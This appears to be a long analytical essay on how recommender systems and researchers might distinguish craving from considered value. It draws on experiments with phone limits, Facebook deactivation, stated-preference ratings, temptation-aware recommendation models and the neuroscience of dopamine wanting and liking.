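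Demand for commitment can mislead in both directions. People sometimes accept a restriction because they are confused or want to please an experimenter. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept renewing their phone limits for 12 weeks, and that those who valued the limits more also reported more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. This is reassuring, but guilt about phones could raise all of these measures. A violinist with an injured wrist might also use a commitment device, such as giving a neighbour the key to the violin case for a month. This shows a conflict between music and health, but it doesn't show that music is the temptation.

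A lack of demand for commitment devices is even weaker evidence. People who don't foresee a lapse won't pay to prevent it, and participants underestimated their temptation by about 25 per cent. A willing addict won't pay either, however strong the craving. Before the experiment, only 5 per cent of the original sample used an app to limit their phone use, so a platform looking for commitment devices then would have found almost none.

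If temptation fades within minutes, a person who must wait two minutes to extend a limit decides in a calmer state, and their answer should be closer to what they would have chosen in advance. The 2026 review describes continuing work on how long that wait should be. A platform could get a finer measure by comparing extension rates at different delays, although some people will give up because waiting is annoying.

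### Taking the cue away

Another test, illustrated by the smoker on holiday, is to remove the usual cues while keeping cigarettes as cheap and available as before, and see whether the person still smokes. This assumes that cues affect temptation but not considered value.

Violinists depend on cues too. A violin on a stand in the living room probably gets played more than one in a case in the attic, and a weekly quartet gets people playing who would otherwise have stayed at home. Some cues remind people of what they care about. Whether people set up or remove their cues helps distinguish craving from value, since a violinist buys the stand while a smoker who wants to quit throws away the ashtray. But this is another test of choices made in advance, so it would not identify a willing addict, who would keep the ashtray.

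An observer who expects cravings to fade in new surroundings can just as easily make the opposite mistake and take a craving for a value. Boredom, loneliness and withdrawal can occur anywhere, so a craving they trigger may persist wherever the person goes.

Outside experiments, cues seldom change alone. By May 2026, at least 37 American states had restricted phones in schools, and Allcott and colleagues cite a growing number of studies suggesting that such rules can improve pupils' well-being or academic results. A ban removes the cue of a buzzing phone, but it also removes the phone itself and everyone else's, so the improvements don't show that the cue caused the harm.

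### After a break

Cravings may fade when a person stops an activity, while values last. If so, someone who stops for a month and doesn't miss the activity was probably acting on a craving, and someone who gladly returns to it probably wasn't.

The payments in *Digital Addiction* led people to take a partial break from six apps. Those who had been paid still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This is good evidence of habit, but Allcott and colleagues point out that habit can also reflect learning or investment. A violinist paid to stop for three weeks would probably play less afterwards too, because their fingertips had softened and their quartet had replaced them.

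The same payments tested Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction. Participants learned three weeks in advance whether they would receive the money. Anyone planning around a habit should have started cutting down immediately to make the paid weeks easier. In the model, fully forward-looking people would cut their use by about 16 minutes a day. The actual reduction was about 2 minutes in the second half of the wait, and a little more in the first half, when the news was fresh. Yet participants predicted quite accurately that the payments would have lasting effects, so they seem to have known about the habit but not acted on that knowledge.

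Other experiments pay people to leave a platform completely. The largest, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. A random 27 per cent could earn $150 by staying off for six weeks. The others could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so that everyone had some experience of deactivating.

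People who stayed off Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, which would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 after leaving Instagram, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Shorter or partial breaks have had similarly modest effects. Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the paid group of *Digital Addiction*, mostly because people could concentrate better, and by the same amount in a 2020 study by some of the same researchers, in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks.

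These averages are weak evidence about craving. People who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it but only 9 minutes less on their phones, and all the time saved on Instagram went to other apps, so the study mostly compared each platform with other uses of the phone. It also left out anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave, a group that probably included both the most devoted users and the most hooked. And feeling better without an activity doesn't prove that a person never valued it. A violinist who stopped playing before a difficult audition might sleep well for the first time in months and still want to play.

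The amount people ask to be paid to give something up is closer to a measure of preference. In the 2020 experiment, people who had spent four weeks off Facebook asked for less money to stay off it than people who had kept using it, and they used it less after they returned. A craving may have faded, or they may have found life without Facebook better than they expected. But someone whose online friendships had weakened during the break would also ask for less, and would have lost something they valued.

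A stronger appetite after a break is ambiguous too. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model interest as something that use runs down and rest restores. If interest is z, on a scale from 0 to 1, one period of rest raises it to

z · (1 + g·(1 − z))

where g is the speed of recovery. With g at 0.5, a person whose interest has sunk to 0.2 is back to about 0.5 after three periods. The violinist who comes home from a holiday eager to play fits this pattern, and so does anyone who has skipped lunch. In the model, a platform can time its suggested breaks so that people use it more in the long run, so a return after a break may partly be the platform's doing.

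### Coming back over the long run

A long record of visits might be easier to interpret than a single break. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues develop an inference method that uses such records. They assume that impulsive use may bring a person back within hours but has no lasting effect, whereas people keep returning to something useful. They borrow the terms "system 1" and "system 2" from Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a single session and apply them to the time between sessions.

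In their model, each visit raises the chance of further visits, and this effect has a fast part and a slow part. At time t the rate of visits is

μ + Σ [ a₁b₁·exp(−b₁(t − t′)) + a₂b₂·exp(−b₂(t − t′)) ]

where the sum runs over past visits, each at a time t′, and μ is the rate at which the person would turn up anyway. Impulse from one visit directly sets off a₁ further visits on average and fades at rate b₁. Utility sets off a₂ and fades at the slower rate b₂. Both a₁ and a₂ depend on what the person saw, so the method learns two sets of tastes for each user, one for moreishness and one for utility, and can then recommend items using only the second.

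The two effects can be separated because they fade at different speeds. Suppose b₁ is 4 a day and b₂ is 1 a day. After two days the impulsive effect has shrunk to 0.03 per cent of its initial strength, while the useful effect is still at 14 per cent. Almost all the extra visits after that come from the useful effect, so the way they tail off gives a₂ and b₂. Subtracting the useful effect's curve from the extra visits in the first few hours then leaves the impulsive effect.

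Agarwal and colleagues prove that visit times determine all of these quantities if the two rates differ, the content varies enough to reveal each of the person's tastes, and what the platform shows does not depend on when the person visited before. Real recommenders will often break the last condition, because they adjust the feed to each user's history.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the model itself. With 1,000 artificial items, the estimates became more accurate as the data grew, and recommending by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Recommending by both sets of tastes together, as a stand-in for engagement, achieved little more than half that utility, even when the two sets conflicted only mildly. The method could not recover the tastes when the two decay rates were equal. The experiment on decay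 rates used more than a million visits by one simulated user, or about 280 years of visits for a person who opens an app ten times a day. The researchers suggest pooling the records of similar users, which would help.

They also state that they do not model long-term addiction, in which a person may keep returning regardless of their experience of the platform. This case matters most for separating craving from value. To see how the method would handle it, suppose that a visit to any of three apps directly triggers 0.4 further visits on average. A video clip app triggers them through an impulse that fades at a rate of 4 a day. A language lesson app triggers them by being useful, and a slot machine app by creating a craving, and both of these effects fade at a rate of 0.1 a day.

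| App | Why the person returns | Extra visits per day, one hour later | Extra visits per day, one week later | What the method infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | Impulse | 1.35 | Almost 0 | Impulse |
| Language lessons | Usefulness | 0.04 | 0.02 | Utility |
| Slot machine | Lasting craving | 0.04 | 0.02 | Utility |

The lessons and the slot machine produce the same pattern of visits, so more data would not tell them apart. The proof guarantees a fast part and a slow part, but calling the slow part utility is a normative assumption. The method can also undervalue things that work so well that people have no reason to return, such as a guide that lets them fix a leaking tap after one visit.

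In a simulation in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026), artificial users chose partly by habit and partly by planning, and the recommender maximised engagement. Most users who found the content highly addictive settled into heavy use against their own long-term interests, while those who found it mostly not addictive gradually left. An observer who took continued return as a sign of utility would have wrongly concluded that the addicted users were benefiting most from the platform.

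Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that useful content and long-term retention usually go together, and expect their method to beat engagement on average even if the model is only roughly right. That seems plausible for news or cookery videos, but much less so for gambling. Long-term retention alone doesn't distinguish craving from value, since many smokers keep smoking for forty years, as long as a violinist may keep playing.

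### Staying because everyone else does

Some people keep using a product they neither crave nor much like, because everyone they know uses it. Allcott and colleagues describe a 2025 study of this by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. Social media appeared to benefit its users when the researchers considered each person's use in isolation, but the overall effect was negative once they counted the harm to people who stayed off. Some users would rather the platform did not exist, but they stay because leaving alone would cut them off from their friends.

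Suppose a student would want $50 to leave an app while her friends remain on it, but would pay $20 for everyone to leave, herself included. Her impulses and her judgement agree: while her friends are on the app, she wants to be on it too, and she would say so a week in advance or after a month's break. She would not pay for a limit on her own use, because it would only make her lonelier. The tests would classify her use as an expression of value, which is correct for the choice she faces. A machine that classified it as a craving and helped her to quit alone would leave her worse off. She objects to everyone being on the app, which she can't change by herself.

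Commitments that depend on other people can expose a collective trap. In an American campaign called Wait Until 8th, parents pledge not to give a child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade have signed, and more than 145,000 families have joined. A smoker who wants to quit, by contrast, doesn't usually need other smokers to agree first. Craving and collective traps can also occur together, since each person who overuses an app gives their friends another reason to stay on it.

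The tests fail for different people, so agreement between several is usually better evidence than a strong result on one. Agreement between advance choices and the demand for limits is weaker evidence, because guilt can distort both.

| Test | Assumption | Value that looks like craving | Craving that looks like value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance choice against choice in the moment | Temptation is weaker at a distance | Dropping a plan to comfort a friend | A binge that the person plans for days |
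| Paying for a commitment device | People pay to restrict what they expect to regret | A violinist who locks up the instrument to rest a wrist | A smoker who doesn't foresee the lapse, or doesn't mind it |
| Removing cues | Cues change temptation and leave value alone | Practice that depends on seeing the violin | A craving that starts with boredom or withdrawal |
| Change after a break | Temptation fades with disuse and value lasts | A violinist who is out of practice and has lost the quartet | A craving that outlasts the break |
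| Long-run return | Impulse fades quickly and utility slowly | A repair guide that people need only once | A slot machine that draws people back for years |

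## Asking people what they endorse

Judged only by behaviour, a violinist who locks up the instrument to rest a wrist looks like someone fighting a craving. A system could clear this up by asking one question, because people know things about themselves that no record of their behaviour contains.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, measured how much people's knowledge of their own tastes improves predictions of what they will like. The film-rating site MovieLens had asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen, and in 551 cases the member rated the film at least a day later. The members' guesses correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding the guesses to all the information the automated systems had cut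 the squared prediction error by 26 per cent. Members had no clear advantage over the trained recommenders in ranking their own films against each other, but they were much better at predicting how much they would like a particular one.

But a rating is also a statement. Someone who overstates their love of documentaries both before and after watching one would count as an excellent forecaster. To infer considered values from ratings, a system has to assume something about what ratings express, just as the gambler's friend had to assume something about what the gambler's words meant.

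### Combining ratings with choices

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, propose such an assumption and build a recommender on it. In their model, each item has two values for each user. *Enrichment*, u, is the value the user gets from consuming the item, and v is its temptation. They leave open whether enrichment means long-term benefit, stated preference or something else, so it can stand for considered value here. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it:

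choice score = c·u + (1 − c)·v

rating score = f·u + (1 − f)·v

The user picks the available option with the highest choice score. The options include an "outside option" away from the platform, such as sleeping or studying. The user rates each item after consuming it, and a higher rating score never leads to a lower rating. The weights c and f lie between 0 and 1 and vary from person to person.

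The key assumption is that f is greater than c, meaning people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. Anwar and colleagues justify this by saying that rating usually takes more thought. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the related claim that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions.

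Suppose a video has a choice score of 8 and a rating score of 4 for some user. If c is 0.25 and f is 0.75, then

0.25u + 0.75v = 8

0.75u + 0.25v = 4

which gives u = 2 and v = 10. The video is mildly good for the user and very tempting. But if ratings in fact weigh the two equally, the same data give u = −4 and v = 12, and the user would be better off without it. With c fixed at 0.25, the estimate is

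u = 8 − 3/(f − 0.25)

and it changes sign when f is 0.625. Nothing in the two scores says which side of that line the user is on.

| Weight on enrichment in choices (c) | Weight on enrichment in ratings (f) | Enrichment (u) | Temptation (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −4 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 9.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 10 | 2 |

The last row swaps the labels in the first and fits the data equally well. Only the assumption that f exceeds c rules it out. For some activities, the last row may be the right one. For example, a violinist might practise scales every evening out of commitment to the music, then rate each session poorly because it was dull.

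A real platform has to infer these scores from which items it showed, which one the user chose (or that the user left), and what rating the user gave. Anwar and colleagues' procedure describes each user and each item by a few numbers for enrichment and a few more for temptation, and multiplies them together to get u and v. It then adjusts these numbers, along with c and f, to reduce two kinds of error: differences between predicted and actual ratings, and cases where an item the user passed over has a higher predicted choice score than the one they took. It also assumes that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution, and that the platform knows their average enrichment, perhaps from a short survey. The estimates of c and f still depend on the simple form the model assumes for u and v.

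### Enriching enough and tempting enough

Knowing u isn't enough to make good recommendations, because people may not consume what the system recommends. One of the three researchers chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. Anwar and colleagues therefore try to maximise the enrichment of what people consume.

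Suppose c is 0.25 and a user's outside option is a gambling site with u = 0 and v = 8, for a choice score of 6. A recorded lecture with u = 10 and v = 2 scores only 4, so the user ignores it and gambles. A popular science programme with u = 6 and v = 7 scores 6.75, so the user watches it and gains 6. A cat video with u = 1 and v = 10 scores 7.75, so the user would also choose it over gambling, but would gain only 1. The science programme is the best recommendation because it benefits the user most among the options they would choose over gambling. Showing the cat video next to it would reduce the user's gain from 6 to 1, because the user would choose the video.

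The advice reverses when the outside option is better than anything on the platform. Suppose a student would otherwise revise for an exam, which has u = 12, v = 3 and a choice score of 5.25. Recommending the science programme would leave the student 6 units worse off. Recommending the lecture would do no harm, because the student would ignore it and go back to revising. The platform should recommend something unappealing or nothing, though few companies would want to.

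In practice the platform doesn't know which alternative the user has at a given moment. Anwar and colleagues prove that if it knows everything else, its best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the available item with the highest expected enrichment for that round alone. Under their assumptions this is

Φ((C − μ)/σ)·u + [1 − Φ((C − μ)/σ)]·E

where C is the item's choice score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outside options' choice scores, and E is the average enrichment of those options. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the first factor is the probability that the user takes the recommendation.

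The researchers simulated 1,000 users choosing among 250 items and 100 outside options, with typical weights of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm picked 15 items a round for 50 rounds. The new method gave users more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks alone, even when it had to estimate the values from past data. When the platform's items were better than the outside options, ranking by clicks or temptation beat ranking by ratings or enrichment, because it kept users from choosing the worse outside options.

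A second test used real ratings from MovieLens. The dataset doesn't record which films people saw recommended and passed over, so Anwar and colleagues generated those lists with a ratings-based recommender. They also assumed that the ratings were free of temptation (f = 1), reasoning that people visit MovieLens to rate films rather than watch them. They then fitted the model, treated its estimates as the truth and simulated 50 rounds of viewing, in which their method again did best. This shows that the method works for people whose behaviour fits the model, but it can't show that ratings are free of temptation. In the worked example, that assumption alone doubles the estimate of u from 2 to 4.

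### The films people mean to watch

Real choices show a gap between what people plan to watch and what they watch, though it can be small. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Each customer ranked films in a queue, which recorded advance choices rather than survey answers, and could hold three DVDs at a time for as long as they liked.

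The researchers had 145 Americans score films on how much they felt they should watch them and how much they wanted to. They then used features such as genre to extend the scores from 500 films to the whole catalogue. Over four months and 101,545 rentals, customers kept the "should" films longer. The model predicted that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

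Customers also sometimes rented two films in one order and returned them in the other. They did so 13.3 per cent of the time when the first film was the more highbrow, and 11.3 per cent when it was the less highbrow. The true effect may be larger, since some customers had probably watched the first film before the second arrived. Even so, most reversals seem to have had causes other than temptation, so a system that treated every reversal as temptation would usually be wrong.

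Customers delayed highbrow films less as they gained experience, which Milkman and colleagues take as evidence that the delay was a mistake people learned to correct. They also asked 121 people who had rented films why they had watched a "want" film first. Nearly two-thirds said it was more appealing at the time. Another 31 per cent said they were saving the "should" film until they were in the mood. This was no doubt true of some of them, but for others it was probably an excuse.

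### Tweets that people say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

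Tweets picked for engagement expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their own political opponents (by 0.17). People valued the engagement-based selection slightly more overall (by 0.06) but valued its political tweets less (by 0.18). The mismatch between engagement and stated preference was therefore mainly about politics, and a system that discounted all engagement equally would have discarded some useful information.

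The researchers then built a third timeline for each person by taking the same set of about 20 tweets and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and sadness, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based timeline. But this was almost entirely because people had filtered out their political opponents and insults to their own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Reflection seems to have removed some of what people disliked about the feed without making them fairer to their opponents.

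Nobody used this third timeline, and with so few tweets there may not have been many polite opponents to include. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment in which feeds that reduced the influence of toxic posts and very frequent posters cut exposure to toxic content, while people continued to enjoy the platform. That is encouraging, but the researchers themselves decided what a better feed would contain.

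### Telling a feed what to show

People can also say what they want before they see anything. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type requests such as "Never recommend me war movies". A language model judges how well an item would satisfy someone who had made the request, and the recommender adds this to its usual score:

total score = usual score + w·(request score)

Asking a large model about every item would be far too slow, so the researchers trained a faster one to imitate its judgements.

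In a trial, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes looking for films with ordinary filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes in which they could also type requests. On a seven-point scale, their average rating for control rose from 4.4 to 5.4 with the requests, and their satisfaction with the recommendations rose from 4.9 to 5.7. They marked 16 per cent of the recommended films as interesting, compared with 14 per cent without requests, but the difference was not significant. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15 to 5 per cent.

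Feeling in control is weak evidence of better recommendations. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that placebo controls, which change nothing, can also make users more satisfied. The drop in films already seen suggests that CTRL-Rec had a real effect. But the participants were film enthusiasts, and eight minutes is too short to tell whether they would watch the films they had found.

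The weight w raises the same problem as c and f. Carroll and colleagues combined the two rankings with a weight of 0.995 on the request, so engagement had little influence. Platforms usually set such weights by experiment. If a platform keeps whichever value of w holds people's attention longest, then how much their requests count depends on engagement. The researchers suggest that users could set the weight themselves, which seems better, although a user can also change the setting on impulse late at night.

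Some ways of asking prompt more thought than others. In tests of *PILOT* (2025), a system for building feeds on the social network Bluesky, quick reactions helped people steer while browsing, and written rules suited more deliberate decisions. A quick reaction to a post may well reflect temptation almost as much as a click does. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that asks people what a feed is for before asking about topics and tone. The researchers believe this makes people reflect.

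Asking about someone's deepest values can miss what they want in a particular setting. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tried ranking posts by each person's answers to a values survey, but also offered sliders to adjust the ranking, because the values people hold may not be what they want to see in a feed. Someone who cares a great deal about tradition may still prefer to look at jokes.

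### A questionnaire on a live platform

The short-video company Kuaishou has tested stated satisfaction at a much larger scale. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, added a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", below some videos. They trained the ranking system on the answers as well as on behaviour, and tested it for seven days on 5.1 per cent of traffic in two parts of the service. In one part, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9 per cent and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7 per cent. In the other, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.5 per cent and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 1.1 per cent. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in both.

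Li and colleagues interpret the extra watch time as a sign of lasting value, but watch time would also have risen if the system had learned to pick more tempting videos that people were happy with while watching. The question appeared after seven seconds or halfway through, when any temptation was still affecting the viewer. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, f may have been close to c. Li and colleagues also validated the answers by showing that satisfied users engaged more with the video than usual. But a questionnaire meant to correct engagement is most useful where its answers disagree with engagement.

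Answers were also very scarce. The platform asked about roughly 0.5 per cent of views and users responded less than 2 per cent of the time, so it got answers for fewer than one view in 10,000. MovieLens members ignored 98.8 per cent of the three million prompts that Chen and colleagues analysed. People who answer may differ from those who don't, and asking them again can't correct for that.

### When answers mislead

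Some errors in ratings are just noise. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people give the same film different ratings on different occasions. With the weights c = 0.25 and f = 0.75, a 1-point error in the rating moves the estimate of u by 1.5 points. If f is 0.5 instead, the same error moves the estimate by 3 points. If the errors are independent, averaging nine answers to the same question cuts the typical error to a third.

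People also claim more respectable tastes than they have, and asking them repeatedly doesn't remove this error, because it biases their answers in the same direction each time. Suppose the contented gamer's evenings have u = 8 and v = 8, giving a choice score and a rating score of 8. If embarrassment lowers the rating score to 6, the model's estimates become u = 5 and v = 9, and the gamer wrongly appears to have a temptation problem. Waiting before asking could make this worse, since people may forget how much fun an evening was but remember that they are supposed to disapprove of it.

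Private answers should help, and so might questions that force people to make tradeoffs. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asks young adults to allocate coins among news sources and compares their allocations with what they engage with. Giving serious journalism most of the coins leaves fewer for celebrity news, so it is harder than just saying one likes serious journalism.

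Delay helps most with rationalised cravings. If a smoker's justification for lighting up comes and goes with the craving, a system can detect this by asking both during the craving and after it. Asking repeatedly but only during cravings would collect the same excuse each time, and the smoker might come to believe it. Delay does little for someone who is rarely free of the craving, or who has repeated the justification so often that it persists without the craving.

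Wording and context affect answers too. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people shifted their own ratings towards a predicted rating they were shown. The answer also depends on whether the question is about being satisfied with a video, wanting more like it or being glad to have spent an evening on it. Someone could easily say yes to the first and no to the last. Asking the same question again later won't fix this. Asking in several ways shows how much the wording matters, and averaging the answers reduces the effect of any one version. If the answer keeps changing with the wording, the person may have no settled view, like Joe with his cake and fruit. A long interview gives the questioner more chances to influence the answer. Stuart Armstrong's one-step hypothetical questions are meant to limit that risk.

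The hardest case is someone who sincerely endorses a preference they acquired through addiction. Frankfurt's willing addict might give the drug a choice score of 8 and a rating score of 8, so the model's estimates of u and v would both be 8. The contented gamer's numbers were the same before embarrassment distorted them. Repeating the questions, even after an ordinary delay, would not distinguish the two people, because both mean what they say and would say it again next month.

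Stray and colleagues raise a similar problem. Suppose a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for such people. Is the platform allowed, or even obliged, to override the user's stated wish to see them? The wish may be sincere and stable. The user might answer differently after recovering, but the platform has to decide what to show now, and recovery may depend partly on that decision. If it overrides the wish, it relies on medical evidence and a judgement about what is good for the user, since the user's choices and stated wishes both favour the videos.

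## Evidence from the brain and the decision process

The willing addict and the contented gamer make similar choices and give equally sincere answers, but they may arrive at those choices in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule out using such differences as evidence, because it covers only what a person does in each situation, not the process that leads to the action. Their paper illustrates this with a hand of poker.

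Alice holds two kings, and the five shared cards include another king and two tens, so she has a full house. Of the 990 hands Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat hers. But Bob has been playing very confidently, as someone with those tens would. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. These goals are opposites, but calling could serve either, depending on how likely she thinks she is to win.

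Armstrong and Mindermann give two short algorithms that Alice might be following. In one, she uses the cards to work out her probability of winning and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she uses Bob's behaviour to work it out and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could see which algorithm she was using could tell from this single move what she wanted.

Someone must still work out what the internal variables mean. Suppose the observer finds the algorithm that relies on Bob's behaviour, but mistakes the number it produces for Bob's probability of winning. Alice then seems to think Bob is bluffing and to be calling to win money. Comparing the number with the results of many past hands would expose the mistake. But the variables in a brain are not labelled, and researchers can spend decades working out what one of them means, as they have with dopamine.

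### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical nerve cells use to signal to one another, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, explain why they came to reject this view. They distinguish *liking*, the pleasure a reward gives when received, from *wanting*, a pull towards a reward. Cues can trigger this kind of wanting, and it need not be a conscious desire or part of a plan.

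Much of the evidence comes from facial reactions to taste. Human babies, apes and rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure liking without making the subject work for a reward. Drugs that block dopamine did not change rats' reactions to sweetness. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate or drank voluntarily, yet they reacted normally when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. They could also still learn to dislike a taste they had liked. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without enjoying it more.

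An animal can also want something that only hurts it. After one or two touches, rats normally avoid a rod that gives mild electric shocks. When researchers paired the rod with stimulation of the amygdala, a region that can recruit the dopamine system, rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Someone inferring the rats' preferences from their effort would wrongly conclude that they liked being shocked. The same stimulation could make rats pursue sugar and ignore cocaine, or the reverse, depending on which one the researchers had paired it with.

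Lowering people's dopamine reduces how much they say they want rewards, including drugs, but not how much they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine-producing cells, gave milkshakes normal ratings even when too apathetic to seek rewards. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

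People may also be unaware of what they want. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for saline. They said both buttons delivered a placebo and they were trying each equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Even careful interviews about their preferences would not have revealed this pull.

In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated, intermittent drug use makes some people's dopamine systems overreact to drug cues, and this *sensitisation* can last for years. If they are right, a month's break is a poor test of whether someone's drug use was driven by craving, since craving can be stronger after a month than in the first few days. A lack of craving in one situation is also weak evidence that it has gone. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes during a long flight, when smoking is impossible,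 but start to as landing approaches.

T, the temptation term in the earlier models, is at most one part of wanting, because the same system also draws people towards things they value, such as food when they are hungry. Measuring dopamine doesn't show how much of wanting is T.

### Learning from surprise

Dopamine seems to help the brain learn as well. Dopamine neurons fire strongly when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead, and their activity dips if the reward fails to arrive. Many neuroscientists interpret this as a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the one it expected. In its simplest form,

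error = reward − expectation

new expectation = old expectation + α × error

where α is the speed of learning. Suppose a cup of coffee is worth 10 units, the drinker at first expects nothing, and α is 0.5. The expectation rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. The errors shrink as it approaches 10, and learning stops when the expectation is correct.

Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain may receive the signal for "better than expected" however accurate its expectations were. David Redish built a model of addiction on this idea in 2004. In a simplified version, the drug adds a boost D that expectations can't cancel:

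error = the larger of (reward − expectation + D) and D

If a dose is also worth 10 and D is 2, the expectation passes 10 on the third dose, reaches 11.5 on the fourth and then rises by 1 with every dose. After 20 doses it is 27.5, although each dose is still worth only 10. A machine that inferred the value of a dose from how hard the user worked for it would estimate about 27.5.

The strict version of this model is probably wrong. It implies that rats should keep learning about any new cue that accompanies cocaine, because every dose produces a positive error. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that rats learned little about a new cue when an old one already predicted the drug. That result is consistent with a weaker claim, that direct stimulation can push the expectation above the enjoyment. Robinson and Berridge emphasize dopamine's immediate effect on wanting more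 than its effect on learning, but they also predict that wanting will outgrow pleasure.

A slot machine puts no drug into the body, and its wins and losses should average out in the basic formula. Uncertainty itself may make it more attractive. Rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that is followed by it every time. Robinson and Berridge now believe that some people become sensitised to gambling and other activities without any drug.

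### Rewards nobody has tried

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain as a learning system, argues that even if the brain learns from a reward signal, people won't necessarily want whatever would produce the strongest signal. People judge a plan by the values they have learned so far, and the reward signal changes those values only after they have experienced the result. People therefore become addicted to cocaine only after using it. Byrnes, who has never taken it, finds the thought of it mostly neutral, despite knowing that it would cause intense feelings.

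On Byrnes's account, a learner need not want direct reward until it has tried it. Most people want to feel good, other things being equal, but would not give up everything else for it, because they have learned to value other things as well. The forum discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* includes two other explanations. One contributor makes the more ambitious proposal that the brain circuits behind existing values tend to preserve themselves and so resist wireheading. Another replies that people may avoid wireheading simply because it would leave them vulnerable and reduce their pleasure later. Byrnes's account seems preferable because it needs neither self-preserving circuits nor a calculation about future pleasure.

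The brain's reward signal is therefore not a hidden record of what a person wants. A machine that treated it as one when inferring preferences would conclude that people who had refused cocaine all their lives were mistaken about their own preferences. After a first dose their behaviour might appear to confirm this, but only because the dose had changed what they wanted. A first concert can also change what someone wants, so such a change isn't enough to show that the new desire is a craving.

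### Gambling that begins with a prescription

Doctors often treat Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who had shown little interest in gambling begin to gamble compulsively, and others develop urges to shop, binge on food or pursue sex. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 per cent of patients on these drugs may experience strong new urges, although not all of those urges become addictions.

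Estimates of how common compulsive behaviours are among patients with Parkinson's disease depend on which behaviours researchers count and over what period. A 2010 survey of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada, by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, found that 5 per cent currently had a gambling problem. About 17 per cent of those taking a dopamine agonist had at least one compulsive behaviour, such as gambling, compared with 7 per cent of those not taking one. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 French patients and estimated in 2018 that 52 per cent of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop a compulsive behaviour within five years, compared with 12 per cent of those who never had. The problems gradually resolved after patients stopped the drug.

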